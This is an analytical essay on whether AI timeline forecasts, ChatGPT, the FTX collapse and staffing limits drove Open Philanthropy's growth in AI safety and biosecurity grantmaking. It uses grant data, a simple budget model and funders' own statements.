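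Open Philanthropy could not solve the shortage by advertising more posts. Partway through the hiring round, it had about 50 applicants for the technical team and 100 for governance. Two staff members who had run earlier rounds said that without the top few candidates, they would usually have hired far fewer people or nobody. One of them, Eli Rose, guessed that the hiring standard had been somewhat too high. Pay was another obstacle. Open Philanthropy based its salaries on those of other large foundations, but it moderately raised technical salaries during the round after deciding that the comparison was wrong for people who could do safety research elsewhere.

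By March 2024 the round was nearly over, and Berger expected it to produce 10 to 15 hires, though he worried that too many would be junior. Open Philanthropy's search for a senior outsider to run technical AI safety then failed. Cotra went back to studying AI progress that year, and Peter Favaloro took over the technical grants in late 2024.

### From 110 staff to another 70 hires

Open Philanthropy nearly doubled its staff in 2022. It had about 110 people in March 2024 and, according to Berger, nearly 150 by the end of that year. These totals include global health, operations and communications staff, so the number of people who could investigate AI grants grew by much less.

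The governance team published its first open request for proposals (RFP) on 17 July 2024. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* (Hazell, 2024) invited applications in six areas, including law, international agreements and policies for AI companies. Hazell had joined the team by October 2023, at least nine months before the call. The technical team had moved faster, because its call for better tests of AI agents opened soon after Nadeau arrived, but most of the money followed in 2024.

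Work that lacked a dedicated person fell behind. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had recognised early the importance of AI information security, which includes protecting models' trained parameters from theft, but that no one had been clearly responsible for it in recent years.

In early 2025 the governance team was again looking for someone to lead US policy advocacy and direct the same $10 million to $30 million in the first year. In its advert, the team called staff capacity "our primary constraint". A later advert from Open Philanthropy described a team of eleven that aimed to give hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people across the organisation in 2026.

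Grantees were hiring too, but most of the available figures are for training programmes rather than governance jobs. MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff in its first cohort. By 2026 it had a few dozen staff and ran several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, according to Coefficient Giving. After doubling in size in six months, Kairos, which has supported university groups since 2024, raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years and planned to double again in the next six months. This growth gives funders more people to hire and more projects to support, but a grantmaker also has to investigate each new organisation.

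### Scott Alexander's objection

In January 2026 Coefficient Giving closed the governance call to new applicants so that staff could spend more time finding and filling gaps in the field. That spring it was still short of applicants for its AI grantmaking jobs and extended the deadline.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who had predicted in 2022 that Cotra's report would move money, questioned the apparent shortage of grantmakers. Commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he asked why charities that needed grantmakers could not hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for them. He also named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars. He argued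 that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop.

The reply from Coefficient Giving's side gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It might be trying to attract other donors, its next project might fall below the funding bar, or it might have found new uses for money since its last grant and be waiting for someone to check them. Only the last reason involves a shortage of staff. The reply also said that most of the new grantmakers' time would go into strategy and creating organisations, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly does not attempt.

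Alexander was right that a funder can do more grantmaking with the same staff if it accepts less scrutiny, and Coefficient Giving partly did so. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. It had made most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million since the start of 2026. In the same September announcement, however, it still named staff time as the main limit on doing more.

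### The model with a staff limit

In the model of one grant budget so far, the funder has had enough staff to give as much as it wants. After the market crash and the loss of FTX, it wanted to give 200. ChatGPT multiplied *k*, the field's importance, by 1.6, and a forecasting report multiplied it by 1.25, so the funder now wants to give 400.

Suppose a funder has 11 grantmakers who can each give 20 a year. Its staff limit, *c*, is 220, so it can give only 220 even if it wants to give 400.

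| What raised *k* | The funder wants to give | The funder gives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 200 |
| The report | 250 | 220 |
| ChatGPT | 320 | 220 |
| ChatGPT and the report | 400 | 220 |

Once spending reaches the limit, raising *k* further can't increase it. If either ChatGPT or the report has already raised *k* enough to reach the limit, the other adds nothing to the gift. Open Philanthropy's flat catastrophic-risk spending in 2023 is therefore no evidence of whether either one changed its leaders' minds.

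The higher *k* makes another grantmaker more valuable. Before *k* rose, the funder wanted to give only $200 million, so a twelfth grantmaker would have had nothing worth funding. With *k* at 800, the next $20 million would do about 70 units of good, where a unit is what $1 million achieved at the starting bar, compared with about 40 from the funder's other uses for that money. Most of the effect of a report or a chatbot should therefore appear first in job adverts.

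Suppose the funder now hires three grantmakers a year, and each gives the full 20 from the following year. The limit rises by 60 a year:

| Year | Staff limit | Gift with ChatGPT alone | Gift with ChatGPT and the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| 2 | 280 | 280 | 280 |
| 3 | 340 | 320 | 340 |
| 4 | 400 | 320 | 400 |

The report adds nothing in the first two years, 20 in year 3 and 80 in year 4. Comparing spending just before and just after the report came out would show no effect, and someone who looked at year 4 might credit whatever was in the news that year.

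The fixed limit is the weakest assumption here. Berger's figures and the faster approvals of 2026 both show that grantmakers can give much more per person under pressure. If Open Philanthropy's leaders had become convinced in 2023 that transformative AI was a few years away, they could have relaxed their checks. They didn't, which is some evidence that *k* had not yet risen as far as it later did, although after FTX they also had good reason to avoid careless grants.

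### Was the hiring a shock?

The hiring changed how much Open Philanthropy could give, but unlike the collapse of FTX, it was a decision by the organisation's leaders, which the forecasting reports may have influenced. The staff departures of 2021 were closer to an outside shock. They left the technical programme without a permanent team just before public interest in AI took off, and nothing suggests that a forecast caused them.

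The timing rules out ChatGPT as the original cause of the governance hiring. Muehlhauser felt forced to hire in 2022, and ChatGPT came out on November 30 of that year. His account also gives little evidence that the forecasting reports prompted the hiring. Cotra's draft had been available to him since 2020, but he still waited because he was unsure what to fund, and a funder can't work out which policies to support from a date for transformative AI.

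When it announced the 2023 round, Open Philanthropy said that the field had less money than the year before and that the boom of interest in AI risk had brought more opportunities, so each good grant decision mattered more. These reasons point to FTX, the market and ChatGPT, and Open Philanthropy did not mention a forecast. The round also opened about six months after Open Philanthropy had put off hiring for its lead programme until it knew how it would divide its money. Its leaders had probably settled much of that question by September, so the hiring may have followed from their decision to spend more on catastrophic risks.

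The forecasts were still part of the background. The governance adverts asked for people who broadly agreed with the premises of several texts, including Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century*, which drew on both Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts. Those premises may have been too familiar to list as a reason for hiring, since every successful applicant was expected to share them. Applicants were not expected to agree on AI timelines, however. A member of the Cause Prioritization team wrote in the October session that Open Philanthropy had no house view on timelines, and that his team might survey senior staff to find out what they thought.

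The forecasting reports seem to have caused little of the hiring in the 2023 round. They could have caused more of the staff growth before ChatGPT, when Open Philanthropy had money to spare and published less about why it was hiring. In either case, the grants that followed came much later. Most of the 2023 recruits arrived in 2024, and technical AI safety grants more than tripled in 2025, under a team leader who had taken over only months before.

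Someone also has to turn a forecast into grants. Cotra and Davidson left Coefficient Giving in 2025, as did Joe Carlsmith, another long-serving AI researcher. In spring 2026, Berger wrote that there was a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan, and that he might rebuild a research team to close it.

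## Comparing grant programmes that met different shocks

The market fall, the loss of FTX, ChatGPT and the hiring round affected some grant programmes but not others. If two programmes faced the same shocks except for one, the difference in their growth roughly measures that shock's effect. For example, Open Philanthropy's biosecurity and AI grants came from the same donors and both lost FTX as a co-funder, but ChatGPT was directly relevant only to AI. The method needs yearly figures for each programme, and the figures for AI safety are poor.

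### Four answers for one year

For 2024 alone, at least four figures exist for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants:

| Amount | Who counted | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| $46 million | Coefficient Giving, March 2026 | Technical AI safety |
| About $50 million | Berger, March 2025 | Technical AI safety research |
| $63.6 million | An outsider using the public grants database | Grants that the counter classed as AI safety |
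| $168 million | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | Technical safety, security and field-building |

Differences in scope could explain the whole gap. If the $46 million is part of the $168 million, the other $122 million went to security and field-building. Someone searching the database for safety research would have left out most of that money. Even the largest figure may be incomplete, because its description does not mention governance grants.

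The database also lacks some grants. Berger wrote that it generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those other donors supplied about 15% of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. Open Philanthropy also publishes some grants late or never. These gaps misled the compiler of *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a spreadsheet of grants by funders linked to effective altruism, who at first saw a "steady downward trend" in giving since 2022. A reader pointed out that the database might lack up to half of Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk spending for 2025. The decline disappeared when the compiler added estimates of the missing grants for 2024 and 2025. The compiler did not correct earlier years, and so warned against comparing them with the later ones.

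Grant labels can also cause errors. In 2022 a commenter on an earlier spreadsheet, *Historical EA funding data* (2022), found only $1.8 million of Open Philanthropy AI grants for the year so far, against $20 million from the FTX Future Fund, and concluded that FTX had given ten times as much. But Open Philanthropy's downloadable file gives each grant only one label, and it listed an AI grant of over $13 million under "Longtermism". Including that grant reduces the ratio to less than 1.4. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (Grilo, 2022) found the same problem, with three grants labelled as AI risk in the file and 107 on the website.

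Finally, large multi-year grants make yearly totals hard to compare. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Counting commitments puts all $55 million in 2019, while counting payments puts about $11 million in each of five years. One rough estimate puts 2019 AI funding from all funders linked to effective altruism at $40 million. That is less than the CSET grant alone, so the estimate must have spread the grant over several years or put it in another category.

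A few grants of this kind can decide a year's total. By the outside count, Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and its average was $1.67 million. Grilo found that the sizes could follow a lognormal distribution, which has many small values and a few huge ones. If so, an average 6.5 times the median means that the largest 5% of grants hold about 60% of the dollars. Moving one of those grants from December to January would change both years' totals noticeably.

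The recent series, in millions of dollars, looks like this:

| AI safety grants | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, outside counts | 46 | 64 | About 400 | No count |
| Open Philanthropy, its own total | No figure | 168 | 351 | Over 1,000 expected |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety only | No figure | 46 | 157 | No figure |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 30 | 13 | 35 | 20 to 40 planned |
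| Long-Term Future Fund | 4 | 4 | No count | No count |

Different people made the outside counts for 2024 and 2025. The 2024 count is far below Open Philanthropy's own total and the 2025 count is above it, so no fixed correction can convert one series into the other. From 2024 to 2025, Open Philanthropy's own total rose 2.1-fold, technical safety funding rose 3.4-fold and the outside counts rose more than sixfold.

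### Twelve totals and too many causes

Open Philanthropy began making AI grants in 2015, so there are 12 yearly totals through 2026, the last one incomplete. Using the website's labels, Grilo fitted a straight line to the first seven and estimated that AI grants rose by about $9.3 million a year, with a standard error of $4.9 million. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about $3 million a year to a rise of about $22 million.

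In July 2022 Grilo extended the trend line and projected $105 million for 2025. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected about $70 million. Open Philanthropy's own total for 2025 was $351 million, though that figure has a wider scope. Some of the excess over the trend line is real, but it combines the effects of everything that happened after July 2022.

More careful statistics on the same yearly totals would not separate these causes, because a regression can divide a change between two causes only if they vary separately. The variables for the collapse of FTX, the release of ChatGPT and Davidson's takeoff report would all be 0 up to 2022 and 1 from 2023 onwards. The earlier reports have a similar problem, because the first full year after Cotra's draft was 2021, when donor assets were at their peak.

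In practice, monthly grant totals can't easily separate the effects of FTX's bankruptcy from those of ChatGPT's release, because the events were only 19 days apart and Open Philanthropy had paused most new catastrophic-risk commitments throughout that time. A grant approved in March 2023 could be a response to either event or the result of a proposal that had been waiting since October 2022.

### Difference-in-differences

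Economists often handle this problem with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one series with the change in a second series that the cause being studied did not affect. Suppose programme A's grants rise from 100 to 180 while programme B's rise from 100 to 120, and both face the same conditions except for one event that affects only A. The shared conditions account for growth by a factor of 1.2, and the event accounts for the remaining factor of 180/120, or 1.5.

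The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that A would have grown like B if the event had not happened. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually check whether the two series moved together before the event. That check requires more years of good data than exist for AI safety.

The five series with usable histories met the events in different ways:

| Event | Open Philanthropy, AI | Open Philanthropy, biosecurity | Open Philanthropy, gifts to GiveWell charities | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Long-Term Future Fund |
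|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in Good Ventures' assets | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the largest cuts | No, but Tallinn's cryptocurrency fell | Partly, through Open Philanthropy's donations |
| Collapse of FTX | Yes | Yes | Only through the split between portfolios | Yes, through more applicants | Yes, through more applicants |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Only through AI's effect on biological risk | Only through the split | Yes | Yes |
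| Forecasting reports | Yes | Only through AI's effect on biological risk | Only through the split | Yes, as public reading | Yes, as public reading |
| 2023 hiring round | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

An ideal comparison series would have been exposed to every shock in the table except the forecasting reports, and none of the candidates was. Although global health has little to do with AI, the gifts to GiveWell charities are the worst candidate because they come from the same budget as the AI grants. If a report persuaded Open Philanthropy to move $50 million from bednets to AI safety, the comparison would count both the rise in AI grants and the equal fall in global health grants, and put the report's effect at $100 million.

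The Long-Term Future Fund is not independent either, since Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of its money in 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is more independent, but its grants are erratic. Its AI safety grants fell by more than half in 2024, while Open Philanthropy's rose by 38% on an outside count. Taken literally, the comparison would imply that some advantage tripled Open Philanthropy's grants relative to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's in one year. That advantage would then have reversed in 2025, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund grew faster than Open Philanthropy's own total.

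Biosecurity is the most useful comparison because it had the same donors as AI safety, the same higher bar for grants after FTX collapsed, and the same hiring round. It also lost FTX money. By mid-2022 the Future Fund had given about $30 million to biosecurity and $20 million to AI.

The model of one grant budget can show what the comparison would detect. Suppose the funder also supports biosecurity, which starts out identical to AI safety, with a *k* of 400, a bar of 1 and 200 from others. The funder gives each field 200. After the market crash and the loss of FTX, the bar rises to 2 and others give nothing, but the funder still gives each field 200. Then ChatGPT and a forecasting report together double *k* for AI safety, and the funder wants to give it 400.

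| What else is true | Growth in AI gift | Growth in biosecurity gift | Estimated effect of AI causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Progress in AI also raises biosecurity's *k* by half | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Staff can give only 220 to AI safety | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Others had been giving biosecurity 250 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The last column is the first growth figure divided by the second. ChatGPT and the report doubled the amount the funder wanted to give to AI safety in every row, but the last column shows this only in the first row. In the last row, the funder had been giving biosecurity 150, so replacing FTX's money there took a bigger increase.

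Even the first row combines the effects of ChatGPT (1.6) and the report (1.25). Neither affected biosecurity, at least directly, so comparing biosecurity with AI safety can't separate the two effects. The comparison can only set an upper limit on the report's effect, and only if the other rows do not apply.

### AI safety against biosecurity

The longest comparison starts in 2019, when funders linked to effective altruism gave about $40 million to AI and $41 million to biosecurity, by the same rough estimate as before. In 2024, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to biosecurity and $64 million to AI safety by the outside count, whose scope is probably the closest to the 2019 estimate. AI grants had grown 1.6-fold and biosecurity grants had shrunk by about a quarter, so the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding rose by a factor of about 2.2 in five years.

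That factor would be the effect of everything specific to AI, including GPT-3, the four forecasting reports, ChatGPT and the field's own growth. The factor is fragile because the 2019 estimate covers several funders and the 2024 figures cover only one. Covid-19 also happened during this period. It made pandemics a public concern and brought in government money, which could have made a philanthropist either more or less eager to fund biosecurity.

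The 2025 edition of *Historical EA funding data* supports the same conclusion. When a reader asked for a breakdown of the catastrophic-risk grants, its compiler found more money for AI than over the previous five years or so, and about the same for other areas.

From 2024 onwards Coefficient Giving has published its own totals for both programmes, and the two have grown almost in step:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2024 to 2025 | 2026 |
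|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | 2.1 times | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | 2.2 times | Over $150 million by September |

AI funding grew by $183 million in 2025 and biosecurity funding by $35 million. But in the model, a higher bar or a more important field multiplies the amount a sole funder wants to give, so the relevant comparison is between growth ratios, which are practically equal. If both biosecurity totals are rounded to the nearest $5 million, biosecurity funding could have grown by a factor of 1.9 to 2.5.

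The pattern continued in 2026. The expected AI total is 2.8 times that of 2025. If biosecurity grants keep up their pace, they will pass $200 million for the year, about three times the 2025 figure. These ratios are less reliable than those for 2025, since Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is nearly as big as the 2024 total.

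Equal growth suggests that most of the increase after 2024 came from causes common to both programmes. Good Ventures was ready to spend more, and both programmes had hired staff. Emily Oehlsen, Open Philanthropy's president, took charge of biosecurity in mid-2024 and of AI in March 2025. She and her deputy then sped up grantmaking across the catastrophic-risk portfolio. Attributing the doubling of AI grants in 2025 to AI timelines would leave the doubling of biosecurity grants unexplained.

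One explanation is that AI itself raises biological risk. In March 2025 Berger noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had said the month before that their models were close to being able to help someone design a biological weapon. A funder who expects AI to improve quickly therefore has a reason to spend more on pandemic defences. If shorter timelines raised *k* by the same factor in both fields, the comparison would show no effect, however large the real effect was.

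Comparing both programmes with the rest of the organisation gives some support to this idea. If Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by exactly 50% in 2025, to $1 billion, giving outside AI and biosecurity grew from about $470 million to about $585 million, a factor of 1.25. The two catastrophic-risk programmes grew by a factor about 1.7 times as large. Concern about AI is an obvious possible reason why they outgrew global health and farm animals that year. Other possible reasons are the new leadership and the technical AI safety team's catching up after years with too few staff.

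Biosecurity also had its own news in December 2024, when more than 30 scientists and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an Open Philanthropy grantee, warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. The warning was unrelated to AI timelines, but it gave a funder a new reason to spend on biosecurity. If it raised the 2025 biosecurity total, that total grew more than the shared causes alone would explain, and the comparison understates AI-specific growth.

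The biosecurity budget was also so small that one fewer $10 million grant in 2025 would have cut its growth from 2.2 times to 1.8 times. If staff time limited both programmes, as in the third row of the model, their equal growth may mostly reflect how quickly each could hire and shorten its investigations.

### Growth before November 2022

The case that the forecasting reports moved funding is strongest for the two years between Cotra's draft and the collapse of FTX. ChatGPT did not exist, Open Philanthropy did not yet have to weigh each extra AI grant against other uses of the money, and its catastrophic-risk grants grew fast.

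Berger's figure of more than sevenfold growth between 2019 and 2022 is hard to believe if it refers to dollars. By a rough estimate, AI and biosecurity together got about $81 million in 2019. Seven times that is $567 million, most of the $650 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for all causes in 2022. If about 30% of the 2022 money went to catastrophic risks, the growth in dollars was closer to two- or threefold. Berger may have been counting grants.

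Rising assets could have produced much of that. In 2021, as markets rose, GiveWell raised $595 million, up from $293 million the year before, and Open Philanthropy tripled its giving to GiveWell's charities. AI forecasts don't explain either increase. Berger says Open Philanthropy nearly doubled its yearly giving and added five programme areas over the two years to early 2024, so its catastrophic-risk teams were growing while the organisation expanded in most areas.

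From 2015 to 2021, Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare grants rose by about $8.1 million a year and its criminal justice grants by about $7.6 million, in 2022 dollars. Grilo's figure for AI is about $10.7 million a year in the same dollars. AI grants grew a little faster than grants for the other two causes, which nobody was promoting with AI forecasts, but the gap is well within the uncertainty of the AI figure. These trends end in 2021, so only their last 15 months could contain any effect of Cotra's draft.

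If a report had persuaded the staff of AI's importance, AI grants should have pulled ahead of biosecurity grants before ChatGPT. The published grants for early 2022 show little sign of this. Open Philanthropy had put $14.4 million into biosecurity and at least $15 million into AI, counting the mislabelled grant. The AI total would reach $28 million if everything else labelled "Longtermism" was also AI work, but some of it clearly wasn't, such as $3 million for short videos by the science channel Kurzgesagt. This is weak evidence, because many grants from those months were still unpublished, but it fits a gap between AI and biosecurity funding that opened mostly after 2022.

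FTX's promises are the other rival cause, and they best explain the growth in 2022. Open Philanthropy's grants for bringing people into catastrophic-risk work tripled between 2021 and 2022, then fell back in 2023 to about twice the 2021 level. Cotra's and Davidson's arguments remained in 2023, and a new report and ChatGPT had strengthened the case for AI safety, but the expectation that FTX would pay for the field's future was gone. The forecasts therefore probably did not cause the part of the growth that disappeared.

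The lasting part of the increase is harder to attribute. If 55% of the 2022 grants had cleared the new bar and nothing had replaced the rest, spending would have fallen to 1.65 times the 2021 level. It stayed at about twice that level, so new projects and FTX grantees who had lost their funding must have filled the difference. Some of those projects could have come from people who entered the field after reading Cotra's draft. Others came from a talent pipeline that Open Philanthropy had been building since well before 2020, including through a $250,000 grant in 2019 to the student project that became MATS.

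FTX's promises may not have been entirely independent of the forecasts. Before he ran the Future Fund, Beckstead led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team around the time Cotra finished her draft. If her work shaped his view of AI, it could have influenced FTX's funding too. But his fund gave more to biosecurity than to AI.

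## What funders said moved them, and what the reports could still explain

Grant totals are consistent with almost any account of how the forecasting reports affected funding, so the remaining evidence is what funders wrote about their own decisions. A statement is stronger evidence if the funder wrote it while deciding, and weaker if the funder had a reason to make the process look good.

### Ten percent by 2036

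Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016, more than four years before Cotra's draft. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support a probability of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

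The figure rested mostly on undocumented conversations with three young AI researchers who were his friends: Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He warned that they were not a representative sample. He looked at surveys of AI researchers but gave them less weight because he thought most respondents had answered without much thought.

Karnofsky's belief about AI timelines affected what Open Philanthropy did. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, AI would still have been a focus area, but a lower priority. The belief also weakened an objection he had once taken seriously, that current technical research would be useless because future AI would work so differently. Prioritizing AI mostly meant committing senior staff time, which was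 scarcer than money.

This is good evidence because he wrote it at the time and pointed out the weaknesses in his own case. Nine years later, Berger called the same forecast "very prescient in hindsight", which is weaker evidence because he was praising his own organisation after the fact. Open Philanthropy's interest in AI was older still, and its list of key writings on the subject includes a 2015 report on AI risk.

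Karnofsky wrote in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (September 2016) that Open Philanthropy had designed its process to give major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers. A forecasting report could therefore have a large effect by changing one or two people's minds, while a widely read report could have no effect.

### What the forecasts were for

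Cotra explained why Open Philanthropy wanted a forecast in 80,000 Hours' January 2021 podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. In 2018 and early 2019, Open Philanthropy was hoping to raise its giving enough for Tuna and Moskovitz to give away their fortune in their lifetimes, and staff had to work out which causes should get most of the increase. Karnofsky's 10% was an important part of the case for AI, but it relied on his advisers, and staff wanted something firmer. Cotra called AI timelines "basically the most urgent question" among the empirical ones that could affect the budget. She had expected a fairly simple check of the advisers' arguments, but it grew into her report.

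This is the clearest staff account of how Open Philanthropy meant to use a forecasting report. Cotra gave it before the market fell and before FTX collapsed, so she wasn't trying to explain those events. But she had a reason to think that more than a year of her own work mattered, and Open Philanthropy was the largest donor to the interviewer's employer. She also described what the report was for without claiming that it had changed the budget.

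In the same interview, she described two ways to divide money between moral outlooks, such as one focused on the far future and one focused on people alive today. A funder could give each outlook a share that matched its plausibility, or it could estimate how much good was at stake under each and give all the money to the one with the most. She thought most reasonable versions of the second method would favour the far future. An AI forecast would have little effect on the division under either method. The shares in the first depend mostly on moral philosophy, and in the second the far future would probably get the money whether transformative AI arrived in 2035 or 2060. Timelines would matter more for choices within the catastrophic-risk portfolio, such as the balance between AI and biosecurity, and for how quickly to spend.

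A few days after the interview came out, Cotra answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that even if he persuaded everyone to move their median date from 2050 to 2032, it would hardly matter, because people choose their work mostly for other reasons. Cotra disagreed, saying that the difference would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities and that staff were working on projects that might convince them of much shorter timelines than hers. Her answer suggests that a median of 2050 had left those priorities largely unchanged, and that changing them would take a much earlier date.

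It also shows how interest in AI could have led to the reports instead of resulting from them. People who already favoured AI work commissioned the forecasts, then looked for evidence that transformative AI would come sooner. They would probably have raised AI grants anyway, so the reports and the grants would have grown together even if nobody had read the reports. Looking for evidence of shorter timelines was reasonable, because early arrival calls for more urgent action, but it made the reports more likely to support increased spending.

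Still, if Cotra had found a 2% chance by 2036, AI would have deserved a lower priority by Karnofsky's own reasoning. She found about 15%, and Davidson's priors report gave about 8%, on either side of Karnofsky's initial 10%. A forecast that confirms what a funder already believes can still affect its budget if doubt had been holding the funder back. Karnofsky was only moderately sure of his 10%, so the reports may have influenced him mainly by reducing his doubt.

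### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Two funders offered money to anyone who could change their forecasts. On 23 September 2022, the Future Fund published its probabilities for three claims about AI and the prizes for moving them:

| Claim | Probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the start of 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
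| AGI by the start of 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |
| Humanity dies out or loses most of its potential through loss of control of AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |

The fund also offered prizes of $200,000 for a new standard reference or a standard critique, and smaller ones for other useful entries. It thought some older works, including Cotra's 2020 draft, would have earned the reference prize.

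The Future Fund's staff wrote that learning they were wrong would change how they allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". This is direct evidence that one funder thought forecasts should affect budgets, but it comes from a contest advertisement, and the organisers had a reason to sound open to persuasion.

In explaining his own probabilities, Beckstead praised Open Philanthropy's reports and cited them heavily, but said he had held most of the underlying beliefs for a long time. He thought Davidson had written the best version of an argument about priors that he already found natural. He had a rough view of how much computing power AGI would need, and noted that Cotra, who had studied the question much more deeply, had reached a similar conclusion. The reports seem to have given him better arguments for beliefs he already had.

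Beckstead's dates were also later than Cotra's. Her August 2022 median of 2040 implied at least a 50% chance by 2043. Beckstead probably knew the reports better than any other funder outside Open Philanthropy, and he knew that her timelines had become shorter, but a month later he still gave 20%. Adopting her forecast would have taken him past the 45% threshold for a $500,000 prize. Differences in definition explain little of the gap. Cotra was forecasting transformative AI and he was forecasting AGI, but the fund's definition of AGI covered any AI that transformed the world to a comparable degree.

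The contest did not change any budget. The fund's staff resigned seven weeks after announcing the contest, and Beckstead added a note that the fund was now very unlikely to pay the prizes.

Open Philanthropy took over the idea of a contest eleven days after the resignations. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promised a new contest with a smaller prize pool, so that people who had already begun an entry would not waste their work. When someone asked about essays submitted elsewhere, he quoted Open Philanthropy's lawyer, who said the organisation needed a licence for each entry because it planned to use the essays to inform "our future research and grantmaking". The lawyer was explaining a legal requirement and had little reason to exaggerate.

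Open Philanthropy (2023) opened the contest in March 2023, offering $225,000 for essays on the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070. The judges were an anonymous panel of staff from both portfolios. Their estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. According to the rules, the panel's views broadly matched Open Philanthropy's published work on AI, including Cotra's and Davidson's. But even the panel's highest estimate for AGI by 2043 was lower than Cotra's estimate for transformative AI by 2040. The contest's stricter definition may explain part of this gap, because it required AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks, while Cotra now thought that automating most AI research would be enough.

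On 29 September 2023, Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners out of 135 entries:

| Prize | Winner | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Evolution gives no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
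| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI that hides its goals during training is less than 1% likely by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Estimating the chance of an AI takeover from comparable past events |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI trained to imitate people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How uncertainty about its inputs affects a forecast of AI risk |

Open Philanthropy gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which people forecast the chances of human extinction and other disasters. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

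At least four of the six winners argued that the danger was smaller or further off than many people in AI safety believed. Schukraft reported no change in any budget or in any judge's probabilities. He explained that the judges had rewarded some essays for their clear arguments without sharing their conclusions. Open Philanthropy opened its 2023 hiring round the same day. It must have planned the round before the judging ended, but the essays evidently didn't make it reconsider.

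The contest is a small test of whether written arguments change this funder's spending, and they don't seem to have changed it much, at least within a few months. It tests only one direction, though. A funder that has spent years on AI risk may find it easier to act on a report that the danger is close than on one that it is not. Open Philanthropy did fund the forecasters themselves, recommending $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute in December 2022, and it later opened a separate forecasting programme.

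### Reasons given after the crash

In January 2023, when announcing the end of Open Philanthropy's pause, Karnofsky explained why staff had ranked past grants by judgement. In theory, he wrote, the right method was to estimate how much each dollar reduced the risk of existential catastrophe and to fund everything above a cutoff. He had tried this and seen others try it, but it had never produced recommendations he believed or understood well enough to follow over his informal judgement. Doing it well would take far more time, which he preferred to spend finding and evaluating grants.

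He had no reason to exaggerate, because he was admitting that a line of research had not succeeded, and he wrote within weeks of the decision. Cotra had said two years earlier that she was trying to estimate how much the last dollar of catastrophic-risk funding would reduce risk. Her estimate may have been one of the attempts he meant.

The admission means that staff did not calculate spending by putting a forecast date into a formula. Forecasts could still have influenced budgets less formally. The team leads ranked their grants partly by intuition, and someone who had read Cotra's report might have ranked an AI grant higher without citing it.

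In March 2024, fifteen months after the review began, Berger explained the new split between the portfolios. He gave the fall in assets, the loss of FTX and the prominence of AI as the main reasons for moving money towards catastrophic risks. He mentioned Davidson's takeoff report only in an appendix, among the year's podcasts and articles. If his own staff's research had helped, crediting it would have made Open Philanthropy look thoughtful. But he was also answering critics who thought its speculations had too much influence on AI policy, which gave him a reason to leave the report out. Even so, its absence from his main reasons is moderate evidence that it played a small part. The timing is weak further evidence, since the review began before Davidson posted his report, though colleagues had probably seen drafts.

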